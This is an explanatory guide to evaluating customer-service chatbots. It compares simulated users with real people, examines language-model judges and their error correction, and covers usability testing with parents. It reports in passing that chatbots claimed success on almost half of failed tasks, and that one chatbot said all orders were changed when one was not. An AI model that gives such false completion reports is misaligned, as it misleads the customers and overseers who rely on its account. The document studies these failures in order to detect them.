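People wrote shorter messages than GPT-4o, with 29% of theirs containing three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, while people used one in 15%. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when later asked which order it was, they typed "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number,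 and confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

A simulated user who supplies details up front can hide the failure a team is looking for. Suppose the council writes a simulated mother who filled in her nursery's own form in July. Because the model's instructions include this fact, it will probably mention the form early on, and the chatbot will tell her that she still has to apply to the government. The real mother had no reason to mention the form, because she thought it was the application.

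Simulated customers were also more accommodating than people when things went wrong. In an airline task about a trip from New York to Chicago, the conversation turned to the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and told the chatbot to add three bags to the booking, even though the chatbot had just pointed out that it was for a different trip.

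A simulator isn't necessarily realistic just because the chatbot succeeds less often with it. Four of the 31 models had extra training to imitate users or other human behaviour, and the chatbot did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

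### Measuring how realistic a simulator is

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into a User-Sim Index, which averages six scores and runs from 0 to 100. Four scores cover the customer's behaviour: style, how much information they give and when, how they handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares the simulator's ratings of the chatbot with people's. The sixth compares success rates on tasks of similar difficulty.

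The behaviour scores come from comparing frequencies. If a simulator does something at rate M and people do it at rate H, the match is

match = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

Equal rates give a score of 100. For short messages, GPT-4o's rate of 1% and the human rate of 29% give 100 × 2 × 1/30, or about 7. For politeness, rates of 49% and 15.3% give about 48.

One group of people scored 92.7 on the whole index when compared with another group, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer and more capable models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. This may be because companies train these models to be helpful assistants, which means being clear, patient and thorough.

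Zhou and colleagues tried to close the gap with a better prompt, which they tested on 50 tasks. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
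| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt helped with the first two, but it overshot on uncertainty and reduced emotion, even though it included an instruction to show frustration. The index fell overall. This was one prompt for one model, so another might do better, but a team that adds "be realistic" to its simulator's instructions should check the result against real conversations.

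The index compares averages, so it can miss a simulator that matches people's overall habits but pursues the wrong goal in individual conversations. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a separate team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in simulated users who were working with a chatbot on documents, apps and designs. In one, the user approved broken work, and in another, the user's goal changed. The behavioural part of the index detected none of the faults, while the team's own measures detected all ten. However, the team had designed those measures after seeing where others fell short.

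A simulated user can also produce realistic success rates without behaving realistically. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of only 61.9, but on tasks of similar difficulty, success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between two groups of people. The simulator was therefore nearly as good as another group of people for estimating how often a chatbot succeeds, but its transcripts would still be a poor guide to how customers talk.

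### When the outcome check and people disagree

After each conversation, the participants in the first Zhou study said whether the chatbot had completed their task. Their answers disagreed with the outcome check in almost half of the 495 conversations. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check (about 127 of 180) to be successful, and 33% of those that passed (about 104 of 315) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

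Some of the disagreement arises when a customer asks for something that policy forbids, because a correct refusal passes the check but the customer may not count it as success. The check also rejects any ending other than the expected one, even if the customer would have been content with it. Earlier audits found faulty tasks and checks in this version of τ-bench, so some runs marked as failures may be fine. But customers can also approve of a conversation in which the chatbot changed the wrong order without their knowing, so these percentages don't establish which verdict was right.

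For a team with its own outcome check, the runs that failed the check but that people approved are worth reading first. They will show whether the team needs to loosen the check or fix chatbot mistakes that customers haven't noticed.

### Differences between groups of people

A single simulated customer also hides differences between real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each completed four of 18 τ-bench shop tasks with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. In the United States, the study compared White participants who mostly speak Standard American English with Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. Most groups had about 40 people.

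| Success rate with the chatbot | Ages 18–34 | Ages 35–54 | Ages 55 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |

The 11-point gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was widest among the oldest participants, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that wording caused the gap. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

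With GPT-4o as the customer, the chatbot completed 50% of the same tasks. This is almost the same as the rate for real speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points higher than the rate for the other American group. A team that tested only with this simulator would not see that the chatbot worked worse for some customers.

The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same chatbot succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that upgrades its simulator and chatbot at the same time could easily mistake the effect of a more capable simulator for an improvement in the chatbot.

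Seshadri and colleagues also tried changing the simulated customers' prompts. Asking them to be less polite brought their results closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants and of speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai improved the match for India, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi made the match for Kenya worse, so labeling a persona as a member of a group is poor evidence that it represents that group.

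### Calibration error

All the American participants together had an average success rate of 45.2%, only about five points below the simulated 50%. The gap is small because large errors cancel out in the average. To detect these errors, Seshadri and colleagues used a calibration error, which compares success rates separately at each level of difficulty.

They first ran each task five times with a simulated customer. This gives six possible levels, from tasks that never succeeded (0%) to tasks that always did (100%), and they chose three tasks from each. Then they calculated the chatbot's success rate with people at each level:

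calibration error = sum over levels of (share of conversations at that level × gap between the two success rates)

People succeeded 39.0% of the time at the 60% level, a gap of 21 points, and 30.8% of the time at the 0% level, a gap of 30.8 points. If each level contained a sixth of the conversations, these gaps would add 3.5 and about 5.1 points to the total. The total for American participants was 15.1 points, so these two levels would account for more than half of it.

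Simulation overstated success on moderately hard tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so a team can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount.

The method itself causes part of the understatement. The hardest level contains only tasks that failed all five times with a simulated customer, so people could only match the simulation or do better. Some easier tasks also land there by chance. A task that simulated customers complete 20% of the time in the long run still has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. The reverse happens at the 100% level, where people can only match the simulation or do worse.

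Luck may not be the whole explanation. A simulated customer works from the same instructions on every run and may lead the chatbot into the same mistake each time, whereas one person in three might phrase the request in a way that avoids it. Three tasks per level are too few to separate these explanations. The overstatement at the 60% level is harder to dismiss, because the success rate there could have moved in either direction.

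A team can reduce the problem by using one set of simulated runs to sort tasks into levels and a second set to measure success. A task that landed in the lowest level by bad luck would then usually have some successes in the second set.

### Who caused the failures

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible for each failure.

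| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A team that studied only the simulated failures would spend much of its time on the chatbot's own errors. When people used the chatbot, most failures began with an ambiguous request, a misunderstanding or a customer who did only part of what the task required. The company should still address these customer errors through the chatbot's design, which is easier to change than customers' behavior. For example, a chatbot that repeats an order back before changing it will catch some of them.

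The 62.2% figure probably overstates how often real customers are responsible, however, because the people in this study were acting. They had to learn details such as which kettle to return from a paragraph of instructions, which they could misread, whereas a real customer would already know.

Both human studies relied on paid role-players, who had no money of their own at stake and may not have noticed a wrong refund. They may also have put up with a chatbot that a real customer would abandon, since they were there to finish the task. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which the participant role-played badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject people who were merely confused, the success rate of 63.6% is too high, and the gap between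 people and the simulators is larger than it appears.

Role-playing alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated users with 1,000 real conversations from 16 types of chatbot use. The simulated users again failed to reproduce much of the friction that real people bring to a conversation, and how well they did varied by type of use.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the instructions in τ-bench let the simulated customer stop only once its goal is met, so it can't give up. The mother who asked about "the tax free hours" gave up after two unhelpful replies. A simulated mother with τ-bench's stopping rule would have kept rephrasing until the chatbot understood her, and the conversation might have passed.

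### Where simulation works well

Simulated users can still be good enough to compare chatbots. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine language models for help with a maths problem or a piece of writing, and then rated the conversation. They had GPT-4o play the same users and another model rate the simulated conversations, and measured the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

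A simulator given only the task had agreement scores of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. When Dou and colleagues also gave it a profile of each user, including what the person already understood, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback, the scores rose to 0.77 and 0.70. This version cost less than 3% as much as using people.

This result is better than either τ-bench study would suggest, but the test was easier, because the measure depends only on the order of the ratings. The scores also describe averages over groups of conversations, such as one model's results on one level of maths problem, so a simulator can score well and still be wrong about any single conversation. And the profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulator was meant to match. A council that hasn't yet released its chatbot has no such conversations, though it could collect some from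 a small pilot.

Two people don't always get the same result either. Dou and colleagues had 34 pairs of participants who worked on the same maths problem with the same model. In 12 of the pairs, only one person reached the right answer, so a single conversation with a person is also weak evidence.

Simulated users can also help improve a chatbot. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that learned when to ask questions by practising with imperfect simulated users, and some of the benefit carried over to real participants. The real participants answered fewer questions than the simulation had allowed for, possibly because they stopped once they felt they had said enough. The researchers could use this finding to make the next simulator more realistic.

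Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare chatbots broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That advice is sensible but largely untested for chatbots that use tools, because both τ-bench studies gave people only one chatbot. The costs do favour it. A simulated shop conversation in τ-bench cost about 61 cents at 2024 prices, while Dou and colleagues paid roughly $11 for each conversation with a person. For the price of 100 human conversations, the council could run about 1,800 simulated ones and use them to choose which two versions of its chatbot to test with parents.

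## Scoring conversations with a language-model judge

If the council runs 1,800 simulated conversations, reading them all to find the ones that went wrong would take 150 hours at five minutes each. Most teams use a judge model instead. It gives a verdict on every transcript, even those it cannot assess, so the team has to work out which verdicts to believe.

### Writing the criteria

A judge's criteria limit which failures it can record. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language-model judge scored simulated conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. People who read the transcripts confirmed 30 recurring problems, half of which fitted none of these criteria. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or order confirmations and scored 113 of those faults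 under brand voice.

The model's notes often described the fault, but they had no effect on whether a version passed. An automatic check decided that, and it tested only for crashes and breaches of a few fixed rules. All 220 conversations passed.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta that starts from a list of failure types. Each type has its own judge, which answers yes or no and gives a reason. For example, one judge looks for false statements, and others check whether the chatbot took the right action, followed the business's procedure or understood what the customer wanted. Further judges check whether the business's own information was missing or contradictory. All the judges use the same store of documents, so two judges can't mark one conversation against different facts.

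Fixed rules then combine the answers. If any judge finds a fault in what the chatbot did, the conversation has a capability gap. If any judge finds that the business's information was missing or contradictory, it has a knowledge gap. Every conversation ends up in one of seven states:

- fully resolved
- partly resolved
- invalid (spam, for example) but handled well
- unfinished but handled well
- capability gap only
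- knowledge gap only
- both gaps

Suppose the council's chatbot fails to give a parent the correct application deadline. If nobody loaded the page on deadlines, the failure is a knowledge gap, and the council can fix it by loading the page. If the page was loaded and the chatbot still gave the wrong date, the failure is a capability gap, and loading more pages won't help. An overall score of 3 out of 7 wouldn't show which gap caused the failure. The council also has to keep a record of its scoring rules, because changing one can change the reported failure rate even if the conversations stay the same.

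The wording of each criterion matters too. "Is the answer accurate?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as accurate. A better version for the council would be "Does any reply state an amount, date or entitlement that the current guide contradicts? If so, quote the sentence from the guide." Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that judges raised fewer false alarms when they had to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint. Stating the requirements the answer had to meet reduced false alarms even more.

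Splitting up a judge's task can also make it less accurate, however. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), judges that broke each answer into separate claims were 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate on one set of questions than judges that assessed the answer as a whole. On another set, they were at least as accurate. Breaking up an answer is different from giving each failure type its own judge, but a team can't assume either will help until it has compared the results with human labels.

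### Checking the judge against people

Refining the criteria until several judge models agree may not bring their scores closer to people's. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified the criteria without any human labels, and the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people.

At Meta, a reviewer and the judge label each sampled conversation separately, and the reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict. The label stands if they agree. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. The disagreement may come from a reviewer's mistake, a flaw in the judge or unclear guidelines. A mistake that the first reviewer and the judge share won't trigger this second review, so it's worth rechecking some of the agreed labels too.

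Accuracy is a poor way to summarise the results. If 5% of conversations fail, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate. Luo and Gao use the net detection rate instead:

net detection rate = share of failures flagged − share of good conversations flagged

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that passes everything scores 0. The rate is also the fraction of a real change that the judge will pick up. At 0.55, a 10-point fall in the true failure rate appears as a fall of 5.5 points.

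When Luo and Gao first audited a set of judges that had been in use for over a year, the judges' net detection rate for capability gaps was −0.022, no better than chance. Nobody had noticed, because each part looked acceptable on its own and the people working alongside the judges made up for their errors. Over three more audits, the rate rose to 0.550. The rate for knowledge gaps rose from 0.299 to 0.686, higher than the 0.553 that people scored with the judges' help.

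People and language-model judges together were more accurate than either alone at deciding whether a task was complete. On one chatbot, the judges alone were right 75.6% of the time, people alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. On a second, the judges and people were each right 75.0% of the time alone, and 81.7% together. These results come from one company and have no margins of error, and too much changed between audits to tell which change improved the judges.

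Human labels also contain errors. When two people separately labelled the same 80 conversations from the coffee chatbot, one found 15 with defects and the other found 9. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those one person had missed a real defect.

### Correcting the failure rate

The judge's mistakes also distort a team's reported failure rate. In this invented example, the council's staff label some conversations by hand and find that the judge catches 80% of real failures and passes 90% of good conversations. The judge then flags 18% of the next 1,000 conversations. That 18% includes some false alarms and leaves out the failures the judge missed.

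If F is the true failure rate, the judge flags 80% of F and 10% of everything else:

0.18 = 0.80 × F + 0.10 × (1 − F)

Solving for F gives

F = (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.70 ≈ 0.11

So about 114 of the 1,000 conversations failed. The judge caught 91 of them, and its other 89 flags were false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. They show that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. The council's judge flags too many conversations when fewer than a third have failed, and too few when more than a third have.

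The corrected figure is less precise than it looks. If the 80% and 90% were measured on 100 failed and 100 good conversations respectively, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 90%, because good conversations are so numerous that a small error in their pass rate changes the estimate a lot. The council should therefore use any extra labelling on good conversations.

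Labels also take time to collect. With about one conversation in nine failing, staff would have to read nearly 900 random transcripts to find 100 failures. By then they would already know the failure rate to within about two percentage points without using the judge. The correction mainly saves work when staff can reuse the judge's error rates on later batches.

Reusing the correction is risky if the chatbot changes. Suppose a new version still fails in 11% of conversations, but its wrong answers are more plausible and the judge detects only half of them. The judge now flags 14.6% of conversations, and the old correction converts that to an estimated failure rate of 6.5%. The council would think failures had fallen by nearly half, although the actual rate had not changed.

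Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing two language models on biology questions. One judge's net detection rate was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Assuming the judge had the same error rates on both models produced a confident result that favoured the wrong model. A team comparing two versions of a chatbot should therefore label some conversations from each.

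Correcting for a judge's error rates cannot help if the judge flags nothing. With the council's error rates, zero flags would give a corrected failure rate of −14%, which is impossible. In one batch of 100 conversations, the coffee chatbot's automatic check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### Choosing between chatbots

Many teams use judge scores to decide which version to release. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested how well this works. The Amazon researchers built 25 customer-service chatbots from 14 language models, running most models at two randomness settings. Simulated customers gave the chatbots shop and airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, producing about 3,700 transcripts. An outcome check recorded whether each task succeeded, and a judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 scored each transcript from 1 to 7.

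The judge ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as the outcome check, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the chatbots' success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, and chatbots that far apart are easy to rank. When two chatbots' success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs (27 of 87). For wider gaps, it did so in only 0.9% of pairs.

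A team deciding whether this month's version is better than last month's is usually comparing a close pair. Some of the 31% may be due to chance variation in the success rates themselves, which had standard errors of three to six points. Even so, a small lead in judge score is a weak reason to release the new version.

Averaging the scores of four judge models didn't help. The average also picked the worse chatbot in 27 of the 87 pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Not picking a winner when the gap in scores could easily be due to chance cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

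### Pleasant conversations that failed

*GAUGE* also tested whether conversations that read well had completed the customer's task. Three people rated 150 transcripts for satisfaction and found 40 satisfying (at least 5 out of 7). Of those 40, 23 (57.5%) had failed the task, compared with 57.3% of all 150, so a satisfying rating did not help predict whether a conversation had succeeded.

The failure rate is high because Bodhwani and colleagues included chatbots that they had deliberately made defective. One wrote helpful messages but always stopped after a few steps and never completed a task. Its average satisfaction score of 4.64 was still the second highest of 12 versions.

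These raters were not the customers, though. They saw only the messages and were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", which makes a weak link between satisfaction and success unsurprising. A real customer knows which items she wanted and may notice when a refund doesn't arrive. The result is good evidence that a pleasant transcript doesn't mean the task was completed, but much weaker evidence of what real customers' ratings would show.

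### What the judge needs to see

Bodhwani and colleagues compared two kinds of judge on the 25 chatbots. One read only the messages and rated how the conversation felt, as a shopper might. The other also received the customer's goal and the chatbot's tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, with instructions to prioritize policy and the task.

| | Judge that saw only the messages | Judge that also saw the goal and tool calls |
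|---|---|---|
| Failure rate among conversations it rated highly | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Failure rate among all conversations | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Chance that a random success outscores a random failure | 49% | 73% |

The message "Your refund has gone through" reads the same whether or not the chatbot issued a refund. The tool calls show whether it did, and the customer's goal shows whether they wanted that refund. But the two judges also had different instructions, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra evidence.

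Kumar and colleagues isolated the effect of the source text by keeping the model and instructions the same and changing only whether the judge received it. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors that the judge flags and the share of error-free items that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source text it scored lower than the cheapest judge did with it.

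In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information. A judge given only this careful answer passed it all three times. When the judge was also given the passages, it found a price range in the first one and flagged the answer.

Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors they found with all of it, so a judge doesn't need a whole manual. But the pages that the chatbot retrieved may be out of date, so the council's judge should see the current guide as well.

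A judge can miss a failure even when it sees the chatbot's tool calls. One simulated customer in *GAUGE* asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders. The chatbot got 12 of 13 tool calls right, left one order unchanged and reported that everything was done. The judge that saw the tool calls gave the conversation 7 out of 7.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 τ²-bench conversations and found that the chatbot claimed success in almost half of the failed shop and airline tasks. Five older judge models could barely tell these false claims from real successes. Given a random pair of one false claim and one real success, they ranked the two correctly at most 65% of the time, even with the tool calls and the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple program that counted words and word pairs, trained on conversations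 with known outcomes, reached 83%.

Advani's result looks worse than the 73% in *GAUGE*, but his test was harder because it left out failures in which the chatbot admitted that it couldn't help, which are easy to spot.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for judges that can gather evidence before scoring, for example by querying a database or repeating a step. Such a judge could have checked the T-shirt order and found that it hadn't changed. If the team already knows what the database should contain, an ordinary outcome check is cheaper and more reliable.

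### Judge bias

A judge may also favour chatbots built on its own family of models. In *GAUGE*, Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the difference was 0.75 points larger on the seven-point scale for chatbots built on Claude. The comparison can't show whether Opus was generous to these chatbots or GPT-5.5 was harsh on them. The two judges still ranked the chatbots in a similar order, but 0.75 points could easily lift a chatbot over a fixed pass mark, so a team that uses one should check its results with a judge from another company.

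Earlier studies also found that a judge comparing two answers can favour one because of its position. Repeating the comparison with the answers swapped will expose this. Language models tend to rate an experience higher than people do, so a judge's 5 out of 7 may correspond to a lower score from a customer.

### Ready-made scores for RAG chatbots

Several software libraries offer ready-made scores for RAG chatbots, many of which use a judge model. Brabant tested scores from four libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) on Orange's chatbot. Two employees marked each answer from 1 to 5. They gave a false answer 2, and an "I don't know" 3 if the documents contained the answer. Their marks had a correlation of 0.85, which is roughly the most anyone could expect from an automatic score.

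RAGChecker's scores came closest to the employees' marks. METEOR, an older measure that compares the words of two texts without using a large language model, also matched those marks surprisingly well.

RAGChecker's "claim recall" is meant to rate only the search step, but it had a high correlation, close to 0.7, with the employees' marks for the finished answers. Brabant suspects that claim recall partly reflects how hard each question is. Easy questions tend to get good answers, so a score that measured only difficulty would still correlate with human marks. But it would be useless for choosing between two chatbots, because both would get the same score on every question.

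To avoid this problem, a team can have people mark answers from at least two chatbots and check whether, for each question, the answer people marked higher also gets the higher automatic score. Brabant's results come from a single chatbot, so they are more useful for ruling out scores that barely correlate with the employees' marks, since those scores aren't measuring what the employees marked.

### Failures that leave no trace

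Judges are best at detecting faults that are visible in a single reply. The coffee chatbot's judge was moderately successful at catching invented statistics and replies in the wrong language. It caught almost none of the faults that depended on the whole conversation, such as the chatbot losing track of which order "confirm my order" meant after two questions about caffeine. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the judge the cart before and after each turn, but they haven't tested this.

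Language-model judges of research assistants also detect some types of fault better than others. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), several leading models were better at detecting badly formed tool calls than unsupported statements, but even the best judge was only 54.5% accurate on tool use.

A judge can also find failures that users never mention. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It classed 63% as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, and others left. When newer models answered a sample of the same questions, they failed less often, but users would still not have complained about most of the failures.

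A team that waits for complaints would miss these failures, but the text still contained signs of them. Potts and Sudhof checked the labels mainly by comparing two language models, so the 63% is uncertain. A failure that left no sign in the transcript would have looked like a success, so their report of only ten failures with no recognisable signal doesn't support their conclusion that the method has few blind spots.

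For example, a judge given the whole conversation, the current government guide and a well-written list of failures would still pass the chatbot's reply to the mother who had filled in her nursery's form. The evidence that the reply had failed was her memory of that form and her later wait for a code, and somebody could have learned about these only by asking her.

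## Running a usability test of a chatbot

Denecke and May, in *Usability Assessment of Conversational Agents in Healthcare*, found no standard procedure for usability tests of health chatbots, and most of the available advice comes from testing websites and apps. This advice needs some changes for chatbots, because participants write half of each conversation and the chatbot may reply differently each time.

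### Choosing participants

The council should look for parents who will soon have to arrange childcare and haven't done it yet. A parent asking about her own child already knows her circumstances, whereas the role-players in the τ-bench studies had to learn theirs from a sheet of paper. She also brings details that nobody would think to put on the sheet, such as a nursery form she filled in last month. Council staff and parents who already get the free hours are poor substitutes because they know that the application goes to the government.

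If the intended users fall into distinct groups, the team needs some people from each. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen recommends three or four people per group for two groups, and three per group for three or more, because the groups will run into many of the same problems (Nielsen, 2000). The council might recruit three first-time parents, three who have had an older child in nursery and three who speak little English at home. Testing with these nine people can show that the groups have different kinds of trouble, but not how much worse the chatbot works for one group. Three people per group would be too few to detect the 11-point gap that Seshadri and colleagues found between two groups of American customers.

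### Writing the tasks

A task should describe a situation and leave the participant to work out what to ask. *Writing Great Usability Test Scenarios*, a US government guide from First Fridays Product Testing, suggests starting with the most important things people come to do, then adding the details they need. For example, "Book an appointment" becomes a story about a parent whose 11-year-old needs physical therapy and gets out of school at 2 p.m.

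Task instructions shouldn't use the words that appear in the system's interface. O'Reilly's *Don't Use Words That Appear in the User Interface* gives the example of a word processor, where participants asked to "check your document's spelling" can search the menus for "spelling". In Carpentries Incubator's *Preparing a rapid usability test*, the bad example asks people to reply using a thread in Slack, a workplace messaging app that has a button labelled "Reply in thread". The better example asks them to show how they would keep several conversations separate in one channel.

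This matters even more with a chatbot, because a participant can type the task straight into it.

| Bad task | Better task |
|---|---|
| "Ask the chatbot for the deadline to apply for funded childcare hours in the autumn term." | "You'd like your child to start nursery in September. Use the chatbot to find out whether you can get help with the cost and what you would have to do." |

The bad version includes the phrase "funded childcare hours", which the search step will match easily and which the mother would never have used. It also mentions that she has to apply and that there is a deadline, which is half of what the chatbot is supposed to tell her. With the better version, a parent might well ask about "the tax free hours" and get an answer about the wrong scheme.

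Giving every participant the same task wording can also make different users look more alike than they are. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and then had language models do the same. One task was to pick a $400 monitor with the highest possible resolution. The instructions gave both groups the product and the budget, and both tended to open by stating them. Sun and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models had framed the task as people do, but the shared instructions could also explain it.

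MeasuringU's *Seven Tips for Writing Usability Task Scenarios* advises keeping the context short and avoiding tasks that depend on one another, since someone who fails to create a file will also fail to delete it. Chatbots add a less visible dependency because they usually take earlier messages into account. If a parent mentions Universal Credit in her first task, the chatbot may use that fact in the second, so each task should start in a new conversation unless the team wants to test follow-up questions.

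### Running the sessions

In a moderated session, a researcher is present, either in the room or on a video call. In an unmoderated one, software presents the tasks and records what the participant does, as Queensland Government's *Usability testing* explains. A remote session can be either kind. Unmoderated sessions are cheaper and let people use their own phones at home, but nobody can follow up a puzzling remark. A moderator would be worth the cost for the council's first test, since the most useful evidence will be what parents say they are going to do next.

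Moderators often ask participants to think aloud by saying what they are looking at and trying to do. The British government's official guidance, *Using moderated usability testing*, recommends this as a way to learn what people are thinking and feeling. Thinking aloud works best when the moderator says very little. Home Office Digital's *Using cooperative usability testing with our expert users* (2022) warns that talking with participants during a task makes the test less realistic and changes how they behave.

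In a chatbot test, a moderator's friendly question can easily fix the failure the team is trying to observe. If the moderator asks the mother what she thinks "applying" means, she may notice that she isn't sure and ask the chatbot. It's safer to stay quiet until she says she has finished, then go back through the transcript with her and ask what she made of each reply. Sun and colleagues instead used a browser extension that asked people to explain some of their clicks on the spot. This captures reasons while they are fresh, but it may make people choose more carefully than they would at home.

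*Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot*, by Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues, describes a complete session. They tested WeightMentor, a chatbot that helps people keep weight off, with 30 healthy adults. The coordinator read each task aloud and checked that the participant understood it. The participant rated from 1 to 7 how easy they expected the task to be, attempted it while thinking aloud on camera, and then rated how easy it had been. Comparing the two ratings shows whether the chatbot was harder to use than people expected. Participants filled in three questionnaires at the end.

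WeightMentor averaged 84.8 out of 100 on the best known of these, the System Usability Scale, where an average system scores 68. Testing with the same 30 people revealed 53 usability problems. The questionnaire alone would have produced an excellent score without identifying any of them.

### What to record

A usability test finds a problem only if a participant runs into it and the experimenter realises that this has happened (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993, *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*). People who are lost on a website usually look lost, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may look satisfied. The team should therefore write down the right answer for each participant before the session starts.

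The table shows what the observer would record for the mother who had already filled in her nursery's own form.

| Measure | How to record it | The mother's result |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Compare her plan with the right answer | Failed |
| Time | From reading the task to saying she has finished | Two minutes |
| Rephrasings | Count how often she asks for the same thing again | None |
| Abandonment | Note whether she stops without an answer, and where she would go next | Didn't abandon |
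| Belief afterwards | Ask "What will you do next, and by when?" | "Wait for my code" |

The time taken, the number of rephrasings and whether the user gave up all suggest that the conversation went well. These measures are still worth recording because they reveal the other mother's failure, in which the chatbot kept talking about the wrong scheme until she gave up. The team should tell participants at the start that they can stop whenever they would stop at home. Otherwise, participants may keep going out of politeness or because the team is paying them.

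The moderator must ask the participant what she believes before discussing the chatbot's answer, and the question mustn't contain a hint. A mother who is asked "Do you know where to send the application?" can infer that she needs to apply. Once she has answered, the moderator should explain the correct procedure, since a real parent who goes home with the wrong idea could lose a term of free childcare.

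The team should also save the full transcript, the passages the search step retrieved and the chatbot's version. The chatbot may give a different reply tomorrow, and without these records nobody will be able to work out what went wrong.

### Coding the failures and rating their severity

After the sessions, observers review the recordings and note whether each failure began in a component, an answer or the conversation as a whole, and what it led to. A single failed task can involve several faults, and several participants can run into the same fault, so the observers then merge notes that describe the same problem.

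A common severity scale, which Nielsen also devised, runs from 0 to 4:

- 0: not a usability problem
- 1: cosmetic, to fix if there is time
- 2: minor
- 3: major
- 4: a catastrophe, to fix before release

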